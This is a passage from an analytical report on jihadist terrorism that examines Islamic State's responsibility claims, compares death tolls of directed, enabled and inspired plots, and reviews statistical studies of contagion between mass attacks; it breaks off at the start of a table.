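Their own article also errs in the opposite direction. Writing less than two weeks after the Nice attack, they took the arrest of several suspected accomplices as a sign that the lone-attacker theory was already failing, but an attacker can have accomplices without having an organisation behind him. The Irish Times' *Evidence of co-ordination of European terrorist attacks* reports that French authorities later found no trace of contact between jihadist groups and either the driver or the suspected accomplices, and thought Islamic State's claim was "opportunistic".

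Even instructions from abroad may be worthless as evidence. Zammit found that the overseas contacts in a 2016 Anzac Day plot were undercover police. His post *Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State* (2018) describes other impostors. A recruiter in Syria known as Rahman helped two Sydney men plan an attack in 2015, but he was reportedly trying to defect and was passing on what they told him. A Melbourne teenager was in touch with both a real planner, Junaid Hussain, and an American internet troll posing as an Australian jihadist, whose messages would have looked as genuine to the teenager as Hussain's.

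Trials correct many of these mistakes because somebody has to establish who the contacts were. In the first days, police may have only a username and a few alarming messages. By sentencing, the prosecution has usually identified the people behind the usernames, and the defence has had a chance to object. That took more than two years in the 2016 Anzac Day case. But 74 of the 141 attackers Vidino and Marone counted died during their attacks, so no court will test what investigators believed about them.

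### Why the counts disagree

Researchers who agree on the facts can still produce different totals. Cragin and Weil counted 17 virtually planned plots in the West, while Zammit's regional counts include 29. Zammit's comparison lists eight American plots. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes documented a planner's involvement in 14 American cases, but they counted all terrorism-related activity, a much wider category than plans for an attack.

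Small differences in the wording of a definition can also change how an attack is classified. An attacker who exchanged a single message with a group has no operational connection to it under Vidino and Marone's rule of regular contact, but would have one under a rule that accepted any contact. The Cipher Brief's *Crowdsourced Jihad* notes that the US State Department admitted in an annual report that it was often difficult to tell whether an attack was directed or inspired.

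### Adopting the attacker afterwards

Abrahms and Conrad (2016) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* that leaders of armed groups claim an attack only when they expect to gain politically from it. Their theory concerns attacks by a group's own operatives, where the leaders normally know who was responsible. When volunteers act on their own initiative, the leaders may know only what the news has reported.

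*Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* (2019), a paper by an unnamed Europol analyst, describes Islamic State as reversing the usual hierarchy. An organisation ordinarily recruits a man before sending him to attack, but Islamic State waited until after the attack to decide whether to claim him as its soldier.

"He was our soldier" can become true, in a sense, because the group says it, much as a university can award a degree to someone who never attended, whereas "We sent him" is true or false whatever the group says. The group can still be wrong about why he attacked. Islamic State's standard announcement said that the attacker had acted "in response to calls" to target countries fighting it, which is a fair description of an inspired attack, so "soldier" did not necessarily mean a trained member.

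Groups also lie about attacks. *Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) reports that groups credibly claim fewer than half of all terrorist attacks. It describes four kinds of lie: claiming someone else's attack, disguising one's own as the work of another group, passing on the blame, and staying silent. A group may have good strategic reasons for any of these.

In *Terrorist Peer Review* (2024), Joseph Brown used a database of autonomous attacks in the West to test which ones Islamic State claims. He found that the group was more likely to claim an attack if it killed people and if the attacker died. Brown argues that this selectiveness encourages volunteers to be more lethal and more suicidal, because they want the group's recognition.

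Brown's regressions support the finding about selection better than the argument about incentives, because they show what the group rewarded but not that anyone changed his plans to earn the reward. The group also benefits when an attacker is dead, because he can't tell a court that he never cared about Islamic State. The Europol analyst found no minimum level of damage for a claim, and the group claimed some attacks that barely hurt anyone. That is compatible with Brown's result, which is only a tendency.

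Kearns (2019), in *When to take credit for terrorism*, found that when the targets are civilians, a high death toll makes groups more likely to claim an attack but makes others, such as officials, less likely to attribute it to a particular group. A dataset with a single yes-or-no column for "claimed" would hide this difference if its compilers had counted both claims and attributions as "yes".

### Islamic State's claims, 2015 to 2018

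Islamic State's leadership issued formal statements claiming the Paris attacks of November 2015 and the Brussels attacks of March 2016, both of which it had directed. From June 2016 it relied mainly on Amaq, a news agency that pretended to be independent. Amaq usually called the attacker a soldier within a day and cited a "security source". This meant the external operations branch, which decided what the group's media could report about attacks abroad.

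At this stage claims were still being checked. After an arson attack in Malmö, Sweden, in October 2016, a go-between allegedly asked the attacker for a statement because Amaq would not publish a claim without proof. In five cases that year Amaq also released a video of the attacker. A video can be much better evidence than a claim, because the group must have obtained it somehow. When some commentators doubted the claim for the Berlin Christmas market attack, Islamic State produced a recording of Anis Amri pledging allegiance (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017, *ISIL's Virtual Planners*). But a video doesn't always prove private contact, since the Magnanville killer had streamed his on Facebook, where anybody could have copied it.

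Islamic State's standards for claiming attacks slipped in 2017. It said nothing about failed attacks in Paris and Brussels that June until more than three weeks later, when it honoured both attackers in a magazine. The Europol analyst suggests that supporters may have been asking why it had been silent. In September a 17-year-old left a bomb on a train at Parsons Green in London. Islamic State attributed the attack to a "detachment" that it said had planted several devices in the station, and its newsletter, al-Naba', misspelled the station's name.

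On 1 October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed about 60 people at a concert. Amaq called him a soldier of Islamic State and, less than ten minutes later, added that he had converted to Islam several months before. The group's leadership issued a formal statement within the hour. By April 2019, when the Europol analyst's paper came out, nobody had found any jihadist motive. Islamic State may have based the claim on online rumours that the gunman was Muslim, which were already spreading among right-wing American commentators. The editors of al-Naba' stopped calling him a soldier in the next week's coverage, but the group never withdrew the claim.

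In November 2018 a man stabbed three people in Melbourne, killing one. Amaq announced the same day that a security source had identified him as an Islamic State fighter. In the next issue of al-Naba', the editors wrote that they had heard about the attack from the media and that most such "heroes" had never met anyone in the organisation. The Australian police also judged that he was inspired.

The Europol analyst concludes that the operations branch and the central media office had largely lost touch by then. The analyst infers this from the timing and wording of published statements, without having seen the group's internal messages, but the Melbourne contradiction is hard to explain otherwise.

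| Attack | What Islamic State published | What is known about contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nice, July 2016 | He was a soldier | No trace found |
| Berlin, December 2016 | He was a soldier; then his pledge video | At least one exchange with operatives on Telegram |
| Stockholm, April 2017 | No claim | An online contact helped guide him |
| Las Vegas, October 2017 | He was a soldier and a recent convert | None, and no jihadist motive |
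| Melbourne, November 2018 | He was a fighter; then that the editors had learned of it from the media | Police believed he was inspired |

### How much a claim tells you

Vidino and Marone found that jihadist organisations claimed 34 of the 118 attacks on their list, or 29%. The share was 55% in 2016 (12 of 22) and 10% in 2020 (2 of 20). Nobody claimed any of the attacks in 2021 or 2022.

Islamic State had lost its territory and much of its media operation, and after 2017 few attackers had any operational connection to it. The attacks were also less deadly, which on Brown's findings would make the group less interested in claiming them. The fall in claims therefore doesn't mean that attackers had stopped caring about Islamic State. The group began claiming attacks in Europe again in October 2023, after a gap of almost three years.

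The 29% figure also doesn't measure how truthful the claims were. Vidino and Marone's list contains only attacks by people with jihadist motives, so the Las Vegas shooting isn't on it. To measure truthfulness, a researcher would have to start from all the claims and count how many were true.

A claim's value in classifying an attack depends on whether the group claims attacks it helped with more often than attacks it didn't. Suppose the group was in contact with the attackers in a quarter of cases, close to Vidino and Marone's figure for individual attackers, and that it claims 60% of those attacks and 20% of the rest. (These two rates are invented, but they imply that the group claims 30% of all attacks, close to the real share.) A claim would then raise the probability of contact from 25% to 50%, and silence would lower it to about 14%. If the group claimed both kinds of attack at the same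 rate, the probability would stay at 25% whether or not it made a claim.

### Taking credit for inspiration

Islamic State has recently made more modest claims, at least in its first statements. After a man killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, it said that it had inspired the attack but did not claim responsibility. It did the same after the Bondi Beach attack that December. According to CTC Sentinel, an article in al-Naba' praised the gunmen for having "answered the call" and said that the group was "not eager to claim all these blessed attacks officially".

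The new wording is much safer for the group because it gives investigators little to check. Police could look for evidence that the Las Vegas gunman had converted and find none, but they can hardly prove that propaganda had no effect on someone who displayed an Islamic State flag. The wording agrees with what the Australian police have said about Bondi, but a group that had secretly helped the gunmen might also have called them merely inspired, to protect anyone who was still free.

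In February 2026 the group's spokesman was less modest, listing the dead of Sydney and New Orleans among the achievements of "our soldiers". No new evidence of a link had become public in the meantime.

### One plot under two rules

Sevdet Besim, a Melbourne man, planned an attack for Anzac Day in April 2015. A friend of his had died stabbing two police officers in September 2014. Besim wanted to join Islamic State, but the authorities had cancelled his passport. He contacted two of its members in Syria whom he had known in Melbourne. One of them, Neil Prakash, advised him to carry out an attack and put him in touch with a 14-year-old boy in Britain. The boy, who claimed to be an experienced jihadist with a wife and child, helped Besim develop the plan.

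Rule A counts a plot as enabled if any member of the organisation encouraged or advised the attacker. It matches the definition used in this report. Rule B is stricter and requires a member to have helped choose the target, the timing or the method. Assume that the boy doesn't count as a member. The label then depends on how much the coder knows:

| What the coder knows | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
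| Besim supported Islamic State and planned an attack | Inspired | Inspired |
| An apparent member in Britain helped him plan it | Enabled | Enabled |
| That person was a 14-year-old impostor | Inspired | Inspired |
| Prakash had advised him to attack and introduced them | Enabled | Inspired |

Even the last row can be disputed. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman wrote that Prakash reportedly helped formulate the plot, which would make it enabled under rule B as well. Zammit's later account, based on evidence from the prosecution, attributes most of the planning to the boy.

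Zammit counts the case as virtually planned, as rule A would. If he used rule B and trusted the court evidence, his Australian total would fall from five of about 19 plots (26%) to four (21%). Researchers could make such totals less dependent on the choice of rule by recording separately who proposed the attack, who chose the target and whether each of those people really belonged to the group, so that others could apply a different rule.

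## Which killed more people: directed, enabled or inspired attacks?

In 2008 two terrorism scholars publicly disagreed about whether al-Qaeda's leaders still mattered. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in his book *Leaderless Jihad* that the main danger to the West now came from groups of friends who had radicalised and organised themselves. Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, attacked the book in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought that al-Qaeda had recovered in the tribal areas of Pakistan and was again preparing people for large attacks. A government that believed Sageman would spend on policing at home, while one that believed Hoffman would spend on intelligence work abroad.

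Volunteers came to account for most plots, and they have killed most of the people who died in jihadist attacks in the United States since 11 September 2001. But al-Qaeda directed the attacks of that day, and Islamic State directed the deadliest attack in the West since then whose origins are clear, in Paris in 2015. Enabled attacks have killed rather few people in Western countries. A more precise ranking depends on whether one counts attacks or plots, and on how one treats a few very large attacks.

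### Three measures

Deaths per attack is the average number of people an attack kills, excluding the attackers. It measures how deadly a type of attack is once it happens.

The second measure is the share of plots that become attacks. If police stop eight plots out of ten, the share is 20% and plot attrition is 80%.

Multiplying the share of plots that become attacks by the average number of deaths per attack gives the average number of deaths per plot. If a fifth of plots become attacks and each attack kills five people on average, the result is one death per plot. This is the best single measure of what a movement gets from a plot, because it includes failed plots.

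An organisation that helps a volunteer may raise the deaths per attack but lower the chance that an attack happens. If contact with the organisation halves a plot's chance of succeeding, the successful attacks have to kill more than twice as many people on average for deaths per plot to rise.

None of these measures gives the total number of deaths, which also depends on the number of plots. A broadcaster with enough volunteers can cause more deaths than a careful commander, even if most of those volunteers are incompetent.

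### The 2008 dispute in figures

*Understanding the Logic* (Harris-Hogan, 2015) sorted 71 jihadist plots in the United States, Britain and Australia between 2000 and mid-2012 by origin. Al-Qaeda's core leadership had directed ten, eight of them before 2004. Affiliates and like-minded foreign groups had helped with 19. The other 42 were self-starting, as were 85% of plots from 2010 onwards. Sageman had therefore correctly predicted the shift towards self-starters, at least in the number of plots.

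Only six of the 71 plots killed anyone. Adding the death tolls gives a very lopsided table.

| Origin | Plots | Plots that killed someone | Deaths | Deaths per plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed by al-Qaeda's core | 10 | 1 | Nearly 3,000 | Nearly 300 |
| Assisted by another foreign group | 19 | 1 | 52 | 2.7 |
| Self-starting | 42 | 4 | 17 | 0.4 |

Harris-Hogan observed that the three deadliest attacks included one of each type and concluded that no type was clearly more effective, which is a strange conclusion to draw from attacks that killed nearly 3,000, 52 and 13 people. A better argument for his conclusion is that al-Qaeda's nine other directed plots killed nobody, so all the deaths in the top row of the table came from the September 11 attacks.

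He also found that the three types were almost equally likely to escape detection. The authorities missed 17 of the 71 plots, or about 24%. At that rate they would have missed two or three of the ten directed plots, and with numbers that small, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

### The American figures

CSIS has a larger American sample that runs later, covering 129 jihadist attacks and plots over the 20 years to January 2025. In 23 of them, the plotter had been in direct contact with a member of a foreign terrorist organisation, and four of those (17%) became attacks. Of the 106 without such contact, 43 (about 40%) did. If contact made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in 20, so this is decent but not overwhelming evidence that contact gets plots stopped.

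The American figures combine directed and enabled plots because "contact" covers more than one kind of link. Of the 23 plots, eleven involved al-Qaeda affiliates, which often trained people, and nine involved Islamic State, which dealt with almost all its American plotters online.

CSIS reports that attacks with contact killed five people on average, attacks without it killed seven, and attacks with foreign help caused about 14% of all the deaths. These three figures can't all describe the same 47 attacks. Four attacks that killed five people each would make 20 deaths. If 20 is 14% of the total, the total is about 143, which leaves 123 deaths for the other 43 attacks, or about three each. At seven each, they would have killed 301 people.

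Other counts show that 301 is far too high. RAND counted fewer than 100 people killed by jihadists in the United States in the 15 years after 11 September 2001. New America, a Washington research institute, counted 104 by about 2019. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2025* (Palmer, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) counted 15 from 2020 to New Year's Day 2025. The last two counts add up to about 120.

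The most likely explanation is that the average of seven covers only the attacks that killed somebody. Dividing 123 deaths by seven gives 17 or 18 attacks, which is a little high but plausible, since *Jihadist Terrorism 16 Years After 9/11* (2017) counted 11 lethal attacks by that year. It would also explain why CSIS says the Orlando nightclub shooting, which killed 49 people, accounts for much of the gap between seven and five. Removing Orlando from 43 attacks that average seven deaths lowers the average only to six, but removing it from 17 or 18 lethal attacks lowers it to about four and a half.

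That explanation is a guess, and a new count may not settle it. CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) comes with a warning that its coding rules have changed and that users may be unable to reproduce figures from earlier analyses. The table therefore gives deaths per plot both ways.

| Plots | Became attacks | Deaths per attack | Deaths per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With foreign contact | 4 of 23 | 5 | 0.9 |
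| Without contact, using the average of seven | 43 of 106 | 7 | 2.8 |
| The same, leaving out Orlando | 42 of 105 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Without contact, using the 14% share | 43 of 106 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| The same, leaving out Orlando | 42 of 105 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The rows based on the 14% share are much more believable. In those rows, plots without contact were slightly deadlier, at 1.2 deaths each against 0.9 for plots with contact. This difference doesn't depend on the doubtful averages. Plots with contact were 18% of the plots and caused 14% of the deaths, so they killed fewer people per plot whatever the total was.

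But leaving out Orlando reverses the order, and reclassifying one more attack reverses it again. CSIS counts Nidal Hasan's emails with Anwar al-Awlaki as contact, so his attack at Fort Hood, which killed 13 people in 2009, is presumably one of the four, although it is better described as inspired. If it is moved to the plots without contact, and Orlando is still left out, the plots with contact average about 0.3 deaths each and those without about 0.8.

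One failed attack could have changed the result much more. In December 2009 a man sent by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch tried to bring down an airliner over Detroit with 289 other people aboard, but his bomb failed. If it had worked, deaths per plot with foreign contact would have been above 13 instead of 0.9. The following year a man trained by the Pakistani Taliban left a car bomb in Times Square in New York, but it also failed.

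These failures may mean that directed plots are less dangerous than they look, because the people who carry them out keep making mistakes. Or the United States may have been lucky, and directed plots may still carry a small chance of hundreds of deaths despite the low average. Twenty-three plots in 20 years are too few to rule out either explanation, but a government that has to plan for the worst case would be foolish to rely on the average.

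### Why lone plotters get through

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Of these, 82% were wholly or partly foiled. Surveillance or an informant was the main reason in about two-thirds of the foiled cases, and family members tipped off the authorities in only three. In 61 of the 114 plots with good enough information, the authorities knew about the plan from the time the plotter first told someone about it.

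True "lone wolves" were behind only 14% of the plots, but START found that 63.2% of the definite or possible lone-wolf plots had some success. That percentage matches 12 out of 19. Since 25 of the 121 plots had some success, the other 102 would have had 13 successes, or about 13%.

Part of that gap comes from START's definition of a lone wolf as someone who had no outside guidance and had not met anyone they took to be a fellow jihadist. A man who confides in an FBI informant posing as a supporter has met such a person, so his plot is counted in the other group. Since most stings end in an arrest, this adds many plots that were almost certain to fail to that group. Someone who truly plots alone is probably harder to catch, but not by as much as the two percentages suggest.

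### The nine deadliest attacks in the West

Vidino and Marone list 118 jihadist attacks in the West, which killed 487 people. Nine of the attacks killed 373, or 77%, and more than half killed nobody.

The table sorts the nine by the attackers' link to an organisation.

| Link | Attacks and deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Paris, November 2015 (130); Brussels, 2016 (32) | 162 |
| Inspired | Nice, 2016 (86); Orlando, 2016 (49); San Bernardino, California, 2015 (14) | 149 |
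| Disputed or unclear | Manchester, 2017 (22); Barcelona and Cambrils, 2017 (16); Berlin, 2016 (12); *Charlie Hebdo*, 2015 (12) | 62 |

In Paris, nine attackers struck a stadium, cafés and the Bataclan concert hall almost at the same time, and 90 people died at the Bataclan alone. Hegghammer (2016), in *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, calls the attack one of the most complex terrorist operations ever carried out in Europe. No known group of untrained volunteers in the West has carried out a comparable attack. Four months later, surviving members of the same network bombed Brussels airport and a metro train.

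The Nice attacker, who had no known contact with a jihadist group, killed 86 people by himself with a lorry on Bastille Day. Omar Mateen, a security guard, opened fire in the Pulse nightclub in Orlando and pledged allegiance to Islamic State by telephone during the attack. The FBI had investigated him years earlier after local Muslims raised concerns about him, according to CSIS, but American intelligence found no contact between him and any member of an international jihadist organisation.

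The four cases are unclear for different reasons. The Manchester bomber had recently been in Libya, where investigators suspected he had received help. A local imam had gathered the Barcelona attackers around him, and it is uncertain how much Islamic State had to do with their plans. The Berlin attacker had some contact with Islamic State, and at least one of the *Charlie Hebdo* gunmen had trained with al-Qaeda, but it is uncertain whether either group ordered the attacks.

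The ranking depends on these four cases. If organisations were behind all four, attacks with organisational help killed 224 people and inspired attacks killed 149. If all four were inspired, inspired attacks killed 211 and attacks with organisational help killed 162. *Charlie Hebdo* almost certainly belongs with the organised attacks, so the first result is closer to the truth, but the margin is not large. The directed total also depends on one network. If Belgian or French police had broken it up in the summer of 2015, only the unclear cases would remain to compare with the 149 deaths in Nice, Orlando and San Bernardino.

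No enabled attacks are on the list, unless Berlin was one. The two attacks in France linked to the planner Rachid Kassim killed three people in total. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point has published figures on 25 European plots between January 2014 and June 2019 by people who had tried and failed to reach a war zone. Most of the plotters had been in contact with Islamic State, so many of the plots were probably enabled. Eight of the 25 plots became attacks, which killed seven people, or about 0.3 deaths per plot.

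It makes sense that enabled attacks come last. Messages from a planner expose the volunteer to detection, much as belonging to a network would, but he gets no training or comrades from them, and usually no weapon. The 2024 concert hall attack near Moscow would be a major exception if online handlers really ran it.

### Did attacks become less deadly after 2017?

In the three years to May 2017, Vidino and Marone counted 50 attacks that killed 397 people, almost eight per attack. From June 2017 to September 2022, they counted 68 attacks that killed 90 people, slightly more than one per attack. The frequency of attacks fell only from 1.4 a month to 1.1. They suggest that attacks became less lethal because people linked to Islamic State were less involved.

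That is part of the explanation. All but three of the 36 attackers with a known operational connection to a group struck before 2018. But the large inspired attacks also stopped. Excluding Paris, Brussels and three unclear cases, the other 45 attacks in the earlier period killed 189 people, or about four each. Most of them died in Nice, Orlando and San Bernardino.

Excluding those three as well, the remaining 42 attacks killed 40 people. In the later period, the 67 attacks other than Barcelona killed 74. Smaller attacks were therefore about as deadly after the middle of 2017 as before, averaging about one death each, but very large attacks, both directed and inspired, almost disappeared.

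Islamic State stopped directing such attacks because it lost its trained operatives, but that doesn't explain why volunteers with no link to the group also stopped killing dozens of people at a time. The caliphate may have attracted more determined volunteers while it was winning. Cities may have protected crowds better after Nice. The decline may also have been chance, since three large inspired attacks in three years are too few to establish a normal rate.

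### What the foiled plots hide

The Norwegian researcher Petter Nesser spent nearly two decades building a record of jihadist plots in Western Europe that includes the foiled ones. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) reports that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of the activity. The foiled plots show that networks have kept planning big attacks and the police have kept stopping them, whereas the launched attacks alone suggest a trend towards small attacks by individuals.

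This supports Hoffman more than a list of attacks would. It also means that only a small share of directed plots must have succeeded in those years, which supports Sageman's view that such networks had become less dangerous. The two conclusions are compatible, because an organisation can keep trying and failing to kill on a large scale.

The share of plots that are carried out also changes over time. Hegghammer found that about half of the serious jihadist plots in Europe in 2015 and 2016 were carried out, compared with less than a third in the previous 15 years. Jihadists killed 273 people in Europe between 2014 and 2016, more than in all earlier years combined. He thinks governments are weakest when a new network emerges, because they don't yet know who belongs to it. Once they have mapped the network, they usually win because they have far more resources.

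If that is right, directed attacks do best in the first year or two of a campaign. The Paris network and the hijackers of 2001 both benefited from this. A 20-year average combines those short periods with long stretches when the police knew what to look for, so it describes neither very well.

Whether researchers count plots or attacks can also affect what they find about causes. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) ran common statistical analyses on European jihadism and found that the results could differ depending on which was counted. Adjusting for how capable each state's security services were did not fix the problem.

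Counts of plots also have weaknesses. In an article for the University of Oslo, Nesser recommends "a solid dose of skepticism" about foiled plots. Much of the information comes from authorities that want credit for preventing a disaster. Nobody can say how many people a foiled plot would have killed, and many of the most ambitious ones would have failed anyway, as the bomb in Times Square did.

### Lone actors and groups

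The political scientist Brian Phillips compared attacks by lone actors and by organisations in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. He found that organisations generally killed more people per attack, as one would expect, since they can pool skill, money and labour. In the United States, however, lone actors were deadlier. Phillips attributes this to strong American counterterrorism, which makes it dangerous to conspire.

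His explanation fits the evidence from informants and stings, but it isn't the only possible one. Many American groups of that period, such as the Weather Underground in the 1970s and the Earth Liberation Front later, mostly damaged property and tried not to kill. They would bring down the average for organisations even if organisation didn't make people less able to kill.

Access to guns probably matters too. An untrained American with no criminal record can usually buy a powerful firearm legally. This is much harder in most of Europe, so an organisation with smugglers or criminal contacts has more to offer an attacker there. Belonging to a group should therefore help less in the United States, even if the police in both places were equally good. As a rough check, the two gunmen at Bondi Beach in Australia killed more people than all the country's earlier jihadist attackers combined, who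 had mostly used knives.

Not all lone actors are inspired attackers, so Phillips's results are better evidence about the value of having accomplices than about the value of having orders.

### What the attackers wanted

Some attackers want to kill as many people as possible, and others want to kill one official or frighten an agency. Anyone who compares death tolls without accounting for these aims will mistake their effects for the effects of how organised the attacks were.

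The American figures from 2020 to New Year's Day 2025 show how large such differences can be. Palmer and colleagues compare four movements, each made up mainly of individuals and small groups without a central command.

| Movement | Attacks and plots | Deaths | Deaths per plot | Deaths in the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White supremacist | 34 | 27 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Jihadist | 19 | 15 | 0.8 | 14 |
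| Anti-government | 22 | 3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Partisan | 24 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

White supremacists and jihadists killed about six to ten times as many people per plot as the other two movements, although hardly any attackers in the four movements had a commander. Palmer and colleagues attribute the white supremacists' higher toll to an ideology that encourages mass killing of ordinary people, while partisan attackers mostly target politicians and government staff. This gap in deaths per plot is as large as most of the gaps between inspired and directed attacks since 2001.

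In Harris-Hogan's sample, al-Qaeda and its affiliates were behind 17 of the 20 plots against public transport and aviation, where a successful attack could kill hundreds. Self-starters rarely chose such targets. Foreign organisations therefore attempt the hardest attacks, which fail most often but kill the most people when they succeed. If their trained men had chosen the same targets as the self-starters, they might have succeeded more often and killed fewer people each time.

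As with the virtual planners' recruits, volunteers who seek an organisation's help may be less capable than those who don't, and the police might have caught them even if the organisation had never replied.

### A few attacks dominate every average

Averages are misleading when one event can outweigh all the others. Comparing the deaths from directed and inspired terrorism in the United States over the 50 years to 2025 mostly means comparing two events. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, counts 3,577 people murdered in politically motivated terrorist attacks on American soil between 1975 and 2025. Nearly nine in ten of them died either in the attacks of 11 September 2001, which al-Qaeda directed, or in Timothy McVeigh's bombing of Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, which nobody directed.

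One response is to leave out the largest attacks and compare the rest. This makes the averages steadier, but it removes most of the deaths, which a study of lethality is supposed to measure. Another is to report the figures with and without the largest case, as in the American table above. When the ranking changes, as it does there, the data can't show which kind of plot is deadlier.

The data are clear on some smaller points. A typical attack of any kind in the West kills at most one person. Directed attacks have the highest known death toll by a very wide margin. Untrained volunteers have killed 49 and 86 people in single attacks, so a lack of skill doesn't necessarily keep the death toll low.

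### New Orleans and after

On the morning of 1 January 2025 Shamsud-Din Jabbar, an American from Texas, drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He was inspired by Islamic State. It was the deadliest jihadist attack in the United States since Orlando.

Before Jabbar's attack, jihadists had killed one person in the United States since the start of 2020, in 18 attacks and plots, an average of about 0.06 deaths per plot. His attack raised the average to about 0.8, 14 times as high, although the number of plotters, the strength of Islamic State and the quality of the police had not changed. Palmer and colleagues therefore treated the attack as a reminder that the movement was resilient, not as evidence of a resurgence.

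Later attacks are consistent with this pattern. So far, no public evidence shows that an organisation ordered the October 2025 attack on a Manchester synagogue in which two worshippers died, the Bondi Beach shooting that December, or Mohamed Bailor Jalloh's attack at a Virginia university in March 2026.

In the European Union, jihadists completed nine attacks in 2025 and authorities foiled another 15, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (2026). The nine attacks killed five people and injured 81. One more attack as deadly as Bondi would have quadrupled the year's death toll. The average was about 0.6 deaths per completed attack, or 0.2 per plot when foiled attacks are included, far below the level of 2015.

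## Do mass attacks set off further attacks?

Some attackers have openly copied earlier ones, usually months or years later. The evidence that one mass attack makes another more likely within days is weaker, and researchers still disagree about it.

Contagion occurs when an attack, or publicity about it, makes further attacks more likely. The effect can appear within days or weeks, when news of an attack prompts somebody else to act, or years later, when an attacker studies and imitates a predecessor. Either way, one volunteer's attack could lead another to act without a new appeal from a broadcaster.

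Researchers look for quick effects in the dates of attacks and for slow effects in what attackers have said and written. Most studies of dates use American mass killings of every sort, including murders within families, so they provide only indirect evidence about political violence.

### A boost that fades

The usual tool for studying short-term contagion is a self-exciting model, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of attacks on day t is a background rate plus a temporary boost from each past attack:

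λ(t) = μ + Σ (k/T) e^(−(t − tᵢ)/T)

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the date of a past attack, and the sum covers every attack before day t. Each boost is largest straight after the attack and fades over an average of T days. Its total over all the days that follow is k, the average number of further attacks that one attack directly causes.

An attack set off by an earlier one can set off others. If each attack directly leads to k more on average, the first leads to k, those lead to k², and so on. Including the first attack, the average chain has 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) attacks, as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.3, that is about 1.43, so 100 attacks that would have happened anyway lead to about 43 others.

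Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, were the first to fit such a model to these crimes. They used a USA Today list of 232 American incidents between 2006 and 2013 in which at least four people died, not counting the killer. For the 176 that involved guns, they estimated k at 0.30 and T at 13 days. For 188 school shootings, which killed one person on average, k was 0.22 and T was again about 13 days. Attacks close together in time were not especially close geographically, which is consistent with national news coverage spreading the effect.

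The estimates are imprecise. For the gun killings, the 95% interval for k runs from 0.12 to 0.56, so the average chain could have from 1.1 to 2.3 attacks. Even if 0.30 is exactly right, the effect on any one day is small. The chance of a mass killing with guns would be about 4% on an ordinary day and between 6% and 7% just after one.

Towers and her colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation. But their estimate of k for those shootings, 0.28 with an interval from zero to 0.62, was almost the same as for the deadlier ones. The data therefore can't show that less deadly shootings are less contagious.

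### Same killings, opposite answers

In *Random Acts of Violence*, King and Jacobson (2017) examined 323 mass killings between January 2006 and October 2016 and found them spread evenly over time. King told the University of Illinois that people had become more aware of mass killings but that the overall rate had held steady. A steady rate doesn't rule out contagion, because a constant background rate and a constant k would also produce one. Stronger evidence against contagion is that, within groups such as family killings or public killings, the events seemed "memoryless", so the time since the last one didn't help predict when the next would come.

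Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek reanalysed the 232 killings that Towers's team had used and found no contagion either. They counted how many came within 14 days of the previous one. The share was 71%, close to the roughly 69% expected if the killings happened at random.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that the contagion model also predicts 71%. It predicts extra killings in the first few days and a shortage after about a week, which nearly cancel out by day 14. A test with a single cut-off at 14 days therefore can't distinguish contagion from chance. The contagion model fitted better when they compared the whole pattern of gaps, and did so again on 102 later killings not used to build it.

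That is a good answer to the 14-day test. But the rival model assumed a constant background rate, while theirs let the rate drift, and that difference may explain some of their model's advantage.

### Public attacks

If news coverage spreads contagion, the effect should be strongest among public mass shootings, which get more national coverage than murders within families and are the closest to terrorism. Studies of these shootings have mostly found little evidence of contagion. Fox and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, studied public mass shootings since 2000 and the news coverage of them. Shootings greatly increased coverage, but coverage had little short-term effect on shootings, and the results appeared to rule out a strong tendency for one shooting to make others more likely. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized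 social contagion of mass killing events*, found no prominent contagion effect among public mass killings, but some sign of a subtle one.

A rough calculation shows how much such studies can detect. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) used a database with 123 public mass shootings between 2000 and September 2024, an average of one every 73 days. By chance alone, about 21 of them would fall within two weeks of the one before, give or take four. If k were 0.3 and the boost faded over 13 days, the number would be about 40, which would be hard to miss. If k were 0.05, it would be about 25, which is within the range expected by chance. Strong contagion among public attacks is therefore unlikely, but there could be a weak effect that is too small to detect.

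For the same reason, well-known pairs of attacks are poor evidence that one attack sets off another. Some such pairs would occur even if no attacker had ever heard of another. A gunman killed nine people in Dayton, Ohio, the day after the El Paso shooting in August 2019, and the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, came less than two weeks after the racist attack in Buffalo in May 2022. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that none of these attacks appeared to be directly linked.

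### Why other estimates are so high

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, estimated much larger values of k. They didn't assume in advance how the boost fades, and they fitted their model to four lists of American mass shootings kept by the Brady Campaign, Stanford University, the Gun Violence Archive and the magazine *Mother Jones*.

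| List | What it includes | Incidents | k | Average chain | Caused attacks that came within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
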